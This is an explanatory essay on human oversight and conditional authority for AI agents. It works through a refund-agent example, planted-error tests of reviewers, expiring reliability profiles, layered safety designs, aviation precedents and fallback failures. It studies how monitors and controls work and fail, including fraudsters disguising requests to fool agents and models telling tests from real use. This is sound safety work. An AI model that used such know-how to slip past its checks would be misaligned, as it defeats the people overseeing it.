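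The evidence Green collected suggests that people do these jobs badly. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled algorithms that assessed defendants, they often did so to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's advice can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone probably won't help much if the bias persists despite explicit instructions.

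According to Green, such rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. Officials and the public feel safe enough to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise question. When it does harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the decision, although the agency's leaders chose the system and designed the job. In the shop, the manager could buy an agent that fails on 5% of claims, give one clerk four seconds to approve each claim, and discipline the clerk for the agent's mistakes.

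Green would keep oversight but first require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

Some evidence is more favorable to human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of a tool for screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Predictions about future crime are also especially hard to check, because nobody knows at the time whether they are right, whereas a clerk can compare a refund claim with a photograph and an order number. But this only suggests that oversight might work better in the shop, and whoever wants to rely on it should still have to show that it does.

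If the shop has no evidence of its clerk's catch rate, it should set c to zero in the error relation and hold the agent to the threshold for working alone, a failure rate of 0.2%, even though a clerk approves every claim. The shop could relax the threshold to 1% only after showing that the clerk catches 80% of mistakes.

### Testing the supervisor

The shop can measure the catch rate by adding claims with known mistakes to the clerk's queue and having the payment system block any that the clerk approves. Airport security does something similar when its software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. If the clerk catches 80 of 100 planted mistakes, the true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. With 100 real mistakes a day, 12 to 28 would get through.

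Planting errors is most valuable when real ones are rare. By the rule of three, clerks must catch about 60 attempted leaks in a row to show that they catch at least 95%. If a real leak is attempted once every 10 days, the shop would wait about 600 days to see 60, and some customers would suffer in the meantime. If the shop plants three a day, using invented customers, it can finish in 20 days.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues was in effect a planted-error test, and its result depended on the type of error. If the study had included only visible failures, the participants would have looked like excellent supervisors. The clerk also must not be able to recognise the planted claims. If they all come from customers with no order history, the clerk will learn to spot them and the measured catch rate will be too high, just as a test score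 is too high when a model can distinguish the test from real use.

Bainbridge objected to the related idea of making the computer fail more often. This would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting the computer and might then do all the work themselves while also checking it. The shop can reduce this risk by telling the clerk straight after each planted claim that it was a test, so that the clerk doesn't blame the agent. The planted mistakes may also keep the clerk more alert than real mistakes alone would, which is useful but means that the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues.

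Rejection rates are easier to check, because the shop already records them. A clerk can't catch more mistakes than the number of claims they reject. If the agent errs on 1% of claims and the clerk rejects 0.1%, the catch rate is at most 10%, even if the clerk reports working carefully. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would likewise consider a bank's claim about how its agent is supervised disproved if approval logs showed reflexive acceptance.

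A minimum rejection rate would be a bad idea, though. Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which rewards disagreement whether or not it is right. A clerk who met a 5% quota by rejecting 500 of the 10,000 claims at random would stop about five of the 100 mistakes and turn away about 495 customers with valid claims. The shop should also have a second person recheck a sample of both rejections and approvals.

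Planted errors can test only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and nobody would have planted the reseller's 400 shirts.

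## How a system's authority should change when conditions change

In November the refund agent gets 1% of its 10,000 daily claims wrong and the clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, so 20 a day reach customers. In January, unwanted presents push the agent's failure rate up to 3%. The shop gives the clerk a colleague, but the two of them have three times as many mistakes to correct and catch only 60%. The number that reaches customers is now

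10,000 × 3% × (1 − 60%) = 120 a day

The failure rate has tripled and the share of mistakes that reviewers miss has doubled, so six times as many mistakes get through. If the shop approved the agent because 20 mistakes a day was tolerable, it should not let the agent continue on the same terms.

The shop could get back to 20 missed mistakes a day by limiting the agent to 20 ÷ (3% × 40%), or about 1,670 claims. Clerks would have to decide the other 8,330, which would take 17 more clerks at a minute per claim. This limit may be stricter than necessary, because reviewers would have only 50 mistakes a day to find and might catch a larger share of them. If their catch rate returned to 80%, the agent could keep about 3,330 claims, but the shop should measure the rate with planted errors before relying on it.

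Changing which claims the agent handles can cost much less. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 daily claims involve presents, and the agent gets one in eight of those wrong but only one in 160 of the others. It then makes 250 mistakes a day on presents and 50 on the other claims, an overall error rate of 3%. If clerks take over the claims involving presents, the reviewers miss 20 of the remaining 50 mistakes.

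| Response | Claims the agent decides | Agent's mistakes that get through | Extra clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 120 | 0 |
| Cut volume | 1,670 | 20 | 17 |
| Send presents to clerks | 8,000 | 20 | 4 |

A shop can choose the last option only if it knows where its agent fails, so a predictable agent can keep more of its authority when conditions get worse.

### A procedure for conditional authority

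The shop can prepare for January by deciding in advance how the agent's authority will change. It first declares the agent's operating envelope. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a written document that lists what an agent may and may not do, which accounts, data and tools it may use, how long the permission lasts, and what would cause the organisation to withdraw it.

Their fictional example is an assistant that pays bank clients' bills. The client approves each payment, and the approval covers only that payee, amount, currency and date. If the payee changes afterwards, the bank rejects the payment. If the payment service times out, the assistant must check whether the payment went through before trying again. That rule would have prevented the refund agent's double payments.

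Next, the shop sets a threshold for each level of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Pay any valid refund up to $100 | At most 20 mistakes a day reach customers |
| Restricted | Pay refunds up to $100, except for presents and vouchers | The same limit, on the claims it still decides |
| Approval | Propose a decision on each claim | Clerks have time to judge every proposal |
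| Safe state | Cancel open transactions and pass claims to clerks | Always available |

The shop then monitors both conditions and performance. Changes in conditions can often be detected sooner. The shop can see on the first day that many claimants never placed an order, but it may need a week of spot checks to confirm that the failure rate has tripled. For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the assumption at stake, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem. In the shop, one entry might state the assumption that no more than 5% of claims come from people who didn't place the order. The software counts these claims hourly. If their share passes 5%, it sends them to clerks within the hour and alerts the shift manager.

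When a trigger occurs, the agent's authority should be reduced without a meeting first. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but require a new decision before anyone expands it. This rule makes sense for refunds, because restricting the agent unnecessarily takes up some of the clerks' time, while expanding its authority without good reason means more mistakes reach customers.

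The reduced level also needs testing, because an agent that handled the full range of claims well in November may behave differently when it receives only part of that range. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving a degraded mode its own explicit boundary. If no reduced level is acceptable, for example because the order database is down, the agent enters its safe state.

The last step is to restore the agent's authority, but only after fresh evidence that it is reliable. The return of the database is not enough, because it shows only that the cause of the safe state has gone. An agent that no longer decides claims on presents produces no new record on them, so the shop should let it work in the background. The agent records what it would have done, the clerk decides without seeing this, and a second clerk settles any disagreement. At 2,000 such claims a day, the shop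 can collect 600 comparisons within hours. Six or fewer mistakes in those 600 would support a failure rate below 2% on presents, which was the shop's original requirement.

### A profile that expires

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose the Agent Reliability Profile, a standard way for banks to write down such conditions. Each Profile records a claim that a particular agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The four parts of the boundary are how independently the agent acts, the setting in which it works, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The Profile applies to the deployed system, including its model version, tools and credentials, so a vendor cannot obtain one Profile for a product and pass it on to every customer.

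The draft defines five tiers of autonomy by the agent's role and by who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person requests | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
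| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at defined hazards | The person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts within its limits without approval at the time | The system, by entering a tested safe state |

An agent's tier depends on what its reviewers do in practice. Hsu and colleagues reclassify an agent from T2 to T3 when the logs show reviewers approving everything by reflex, even if the software hasn't changed.

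There are twelve action classes, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo: reading, analysing, drafting for a person, recommending, writing internal records, committing internal changes, communicating with outsiders, making bounded transactions, moving funds, filing with regulators, changing access or infrastructure, and delegating to other agents. A Profile lists the permitted and prohibited classes and sets floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not fabricate facts in its reports.

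In one worked example, a bank uses an agent to sort out payments that have gone wrong. The agent operates at T2, so it may read, analyse, draft and write internal records, but may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. The bank has tested these limits itself. When the agent attempts to move funds, the bank's software blocks and logs the attempt. Later, the vendor releases a new version of the model. Because the Profile lists model changes as invalidating, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

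Other changes that ordinarily void a Profile include a new setting, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate to one another. Even without such a change, the Profile expires at the end of its validity window, which is one month in the draft's two detailed examples.

Suspending a Profile doesn't necessarily stop the agent. When a Profile is voided, the draft sends the deployment back to the bank's governance process for a new decision. Unless the bank has already decided what the agent may do in the meantime, it could keep working while the committee waits for test results. The draft also doesn't specify which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. Without that distinction, a bank whose vendor updates the model every week would have suspended Profiles much of the time.

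American regulators have left room for such schemes. According to Hsu and colleagues, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. Hsu, a former acting head of one of those agencies, and the other writers argue that this gives banks flexibility but leaves it unclear what supervisors expect. Several of the writers work for MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the Profile, so they have an interest in filling that gap. They have not yet shown that Profiles predict which agents will fail.

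### Cutting the plan down

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that reduces a system's authority within a single task. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot moves. The second checks whether current conditions fall inside the operating envelope. The third controls the robot's movements, for example by stopping it when somebody steps into the corridor.

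If conditions are inside the envelope, the second layer lets the plan go ahead unchanged. If not, it removes the parts that current conditions don't allow, and the robot carries out the rest. When staff are performing a clinical procedure in Room 15, the robot skips that room, tells the caregiver and still visits the other two. When the corridor to Room 12 is dim but passable, the robot goes more slowly. If the layers set different speed limits, the robot follows the lowest, and it stays out of any area that even one layer forbids. If the robot leaves the envelope altogether, it goes into a safe state.

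Removing part of a plan can make the rest harmful. Suppose the refund agent plans to cancel a replacement kettle and then refund the customer. If the order system is down and the software removes only the first step, the customer gets both the refund and the kettle. Bensalem and colleagues partly address this by letting a lower layer send a plan back for revision when the system cannot complete it safely. The refund agent would need that check before the payment.

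They also estimate how safe the whole arrangement would be. If the three layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, they fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so at least one layer fails on 23% of tasks and the system is safe on only 77%. If each layer screens out cases that would have troubled the next, the figure could be higher:

95% × 94% × 96% = 86%

The second and third numbers are success rates on tasks that have passed the earlier layers. The inputs are illustrative, and Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments.

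The paper wrongly presents another of its formulas as a lower bound on safety. That formula gives 83.0%, but the paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%. With three layers, adding back the overlaps between pairs of failures produces an upper bound, so a regulator who used it as a guarantee would overstate the system's safety. The 77% figure is a valid minimum if the three success rates are right, but those rates are hard to measure because a language model's steps depend on one another and its behaviour can drift.

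### Adjusting trust as evidence arrives

The layered design responds to conditions that somebody has listed. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that responds to accumulating evidence instead. It combines the AI system's recommendation with one from a reference process that the organisation has validated separately:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

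The weight α runs from 0, where the AI's recommendation has no effect, to 1, where it alone determines the decision. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares and the reference process recommends 40%, then with α at 0.25 the fund puts 50% into shares.

To choose α, the policy keeps a running estimate of the state of the world, such as a 90% chance that the market is calm and a 10% chance of a crash. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as new evidence arrives. From them it calculates a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

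Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the estimate is, from 0 to 1, D measures how far the estimate has just shifted, and C is the expected loss. The policy sets α to maximise expected results over time, minus penalties for risk, for departing from the reference, for intervening, and for α × Belief-at-Risk. Uncertainty therefore counts against the AI only to the extent that the organisation relies on the AI.

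Suppose a crash would cost 10 units and a calm market would cost nothing. With a steady 10% chance of a crash, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.5. If new evidence raises the chance to 50%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 7.6, which strongly favors cutting α. But if the chance then settles at 99%, Belief-at-Risk falls to 0.8 because little uncertainty remains. Belief-at-Risk alone would therefore be a poor warning of a nearly certain disaster, and the policy has to rely on the separate penalty for risk in that case. Dixon says that other formulas could replace this one.

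Dixon tested the Bayesian policy on simulated markets against five simpler rules, including a fixed α and a rule based on the AI's stated confidence. On a score that rewards useful delegation and penalises risk, intervention and switching, the Bayesian policy did best when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was always poor, a rule that shrank the AI's influence did better. The Bayesian policy is designed to maximise something close to this score, so the comparison somewhat favoured it. Its average investment performance matched that of the confidence rule.

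In simulations of an AI that deteriorated, the policy cut the worst loss from 35% of the fund to 12.5%. But ignoring the AI altogether would have cut it to 11.8%, with slightly lower growth. The policy mainly helps an organisation that wants to use the AI and can't tell in advance whether it will fail.

A replay of historical market data was less encouraging. When Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's authority (α) from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the fund's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. An organisation that adopts such a policy should therefore check outcomes as well as whether α moves correctly.

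Averaging also suits investments better than refunds, because a fund can hold a mixture of two portfolios but the shop can't half-refuse a claim. The shop could use α as the share of claims the agent decides, but that would be cutting volume again. The layered design is better at removing one kind of claim, the choice that saved the shop 13 clerks, but only if somebody has thought to list presents. The shop could use listed conditions for changes it can foresee and evidence of performance for the rest.

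### How far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport

Airlines have worked under conditional authority for decades. Under US rules, a twin-engine airliner must normally stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. To fly further away, the aircraft type and the airline both need approval, which depends partly on how often the engines shut down in flight. The FAA's regulations set one limit for the type's worldwide fleet, which the manufacturer must act to maintain, and another for each airline:

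| Permitted diversion time | Worldwide limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first worldwide limit tightens to 0.02 once airlines have made the changes their approval requires. The North Pacific has a special allowance of 207 minutes.

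These limits let aircraft fly further while lowering the risk of losing both engines. If each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, and the flight to the nearest airport takes t hours, the chance per flight hour that one engine fails and the other follows before landing is about

2 × λ × λ × t

If engine failures are independent, a twin-engine aircraft with 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours has a one in 100 million chance, per flight hour, of losing one engine and then the other during a two-hour diversion. With 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a three-hour diversion, the chance is about one in 400 million. An aircraft with the more reliable engines can therefore be allowed an extra hour of diversion and still be about four times less likely to lose both.

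The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all its engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed in Miami. The FAA's rules for extended flights now restrict work on similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit, so that one mistake is less likely to disable more than one engine.

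An airline that exceeds its allowed rate of engine shutdowns doesn't automatically lose its permission to fly long routes. It must review its operations for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. This is sensible because an airline can exceed the rate by chance. For example, an airline with 20 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 160,000 engine hours. If its true rate is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, it would average about three a year, but it would still have a 22% chance of five or more, enough to exceed the 0.03 trigger.

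The precedent is encouraging for thresholds that change with authority, but engines are easier to regulate than agents. Crews notice engine shutdowns, and airlines record both the shutdowns and the hours flown. One route to approval requires 250,000 engine hours of experience, enough to expect five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. With an agent, a wrong refund may go unnoticed, and the maker may replace the model before anyone has collected comparable experience.

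### When asking for help makes things worse

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. According to an account Waymo published a few days later, its driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

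The remote check was a sensible way to reduce authority at one unfamiliar junction. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the larger outage, the same condition caused many cars to request help at once. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 60, then after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes in the road.

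Waymo responded by giving its cars more authority. It updated the fleet with information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although the figure doesn't separate the crossings a car made alone from those that staff confirmed. This case is an exception to the rule that a system should always have less authority in abnormal conditions. Cuneo and colleagues' requirement of a new decision can still apply if the company makes that decision before the next outage and tests the new behaviour first.

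The shop could face the same problem with people. If a trigger sends 8,330 claims to four clerks, they will decide about 1,920 a day and the backlog will grow by about 6,400. Most refunds can wait, but a driver who must take over a moving car has only seconds. Someone who has only been watching may not know what is happening. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person taking over the current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left. Hsu and colleagues would also measure how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and to gain competent control. An organisation should test many handovers at once and reduce the system's authority early enough for people to prepare.

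Fallbacks can fail together in other ways. A backup agent that uses the same model as the main agent may share that model's faults, and a network failure could take down both the agent and the clerks' screens. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the lowest layer on a model of physical movement that shares nothing with the language model. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, conclude that fallback and final authority in transport should stay with independently verifiable systems or accountable people. They reviewed 42 groups of studies on transport agents built around large AI models. None provided substantial evidence about robustness and failure or had reached sustained routine use, so the literature offers little help in predicting how these agents' fallbacks will behave in a real emergency.

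### Flickering and missed changes

A system can switch back and forth between levels of authority if it loses and regains authority at the same threshold. Suppose clerks check 100 random claims a day, and the agent loses its full authority whenever they find three or more mistakes and regains it the next day they find fewer. If the agent makes mistakes on 2% of claims, the clerks will find three or more on about 32% of days. Its level would change about 13 times a month even though nothing about the agent had changed, and the clerks would not know which claims to expect.

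The shop could reduce this with a stricter rule for regaining authority, such as no more than seven mistakes in a week's 700 checks. An agent that still fails on 2% of claims would pass about 3% of the time, while one that had returned to 1% would pass about 60% of the time, so some recovered agents would have to wait another week. Repeated attempts weaken the rule, because an agent that stays at 2% has a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting automatic attempts at recovery, and the shop could similarly require an explanation of the original failures after two unsuccessful weeks. Dixon's benchmark instead penalizes switching, which discourages changes that bring only a small gain.

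These rules help only if somebody notices that conditions have changed, and an agent's own judgement is an unreliable way to detect that. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models missed about 12% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 71% when somebody had disguised the requests. A fraudster would likewise disguise a request so that the agent treated a present as an ordinary purchase. The shop should therefore use ordinary software to check the order number against the customer's account, instead of relying on the agent to recognise a present.

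The best argument for permission that expires is that some changes will escape every detector. If the shop fails to notice its January problem, 100 extra mistakes a day reach customers. A monthly renewal test that detects the problem would limit the total to about 3,000, and a weekly one to 700. Hsu and colleagues mention that a Profile could be revoked automatically after a set number of days unless somebody renews it using fresh information. This puts the burden on whoever wants the agent to continue. It works only if renewal involves a real test, since a manager who renews the permission every Monday without checking the agent won't find the problem. For rare and irreversible harms, a fixed permission limit remains safer than any schedule of tests.

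### When stopping is dangerous

The refund agent can cancel a transaction and wait, but a robot holding up a patient cannot safely switch off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore suggests other safe states, such as supporting the patient steadily until a person takes over.

In war, an enemy may also want the system to stop. Suppose a ship's anti-missile gun fires without approval because there is no time to ask. Jamming makes its sensors less reliable, so it has a 2% chance of firing at a passing aircraft in the next hour. Switching it off removes that risk but raises the chance that an incoming missile will hit the ship from 5% to 50%. If firing at an aircraft and being hit by a missile were equally bad, the gun should stay on whenever the chance of an attack in that hour is above about 4.4% (2 ÷ 45). In a quiet port, the crew should switch it off at the first sign of jamming.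 In the middle of a battle, jamming may be a reason to keep it on, because it may mean an attack is coming.

A fixed rule that jamming always disables the gun would give the enemy a reason to jam the ship before firing on it. But if a commander can waive every threshold in an emergency, the thresholds offer no protection when they are most needed. Sofia and colleagues want military software to degrade gracefully and adjust the risk it accepts while running, instead of failing outright. That could save the ship, but it also means accepting more risk just when the sensors are least reliable. Under the law of war, a commander still can't treat the loss of a passing airliner as acceptable merely because the odds favour the ship.

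A reduced mode that has been tested would be better than either extreme. Under jamming, the gun might be allowed to fire only at objects approaching the ship at missile speed within a few kilometres, and only a set number of times before a person must renew its permission. The navy would have to test that mode under jamming and decide beforehand who may switch it on. The commander would still have to judge how likely an attack is, because testing the gun can't determine that.
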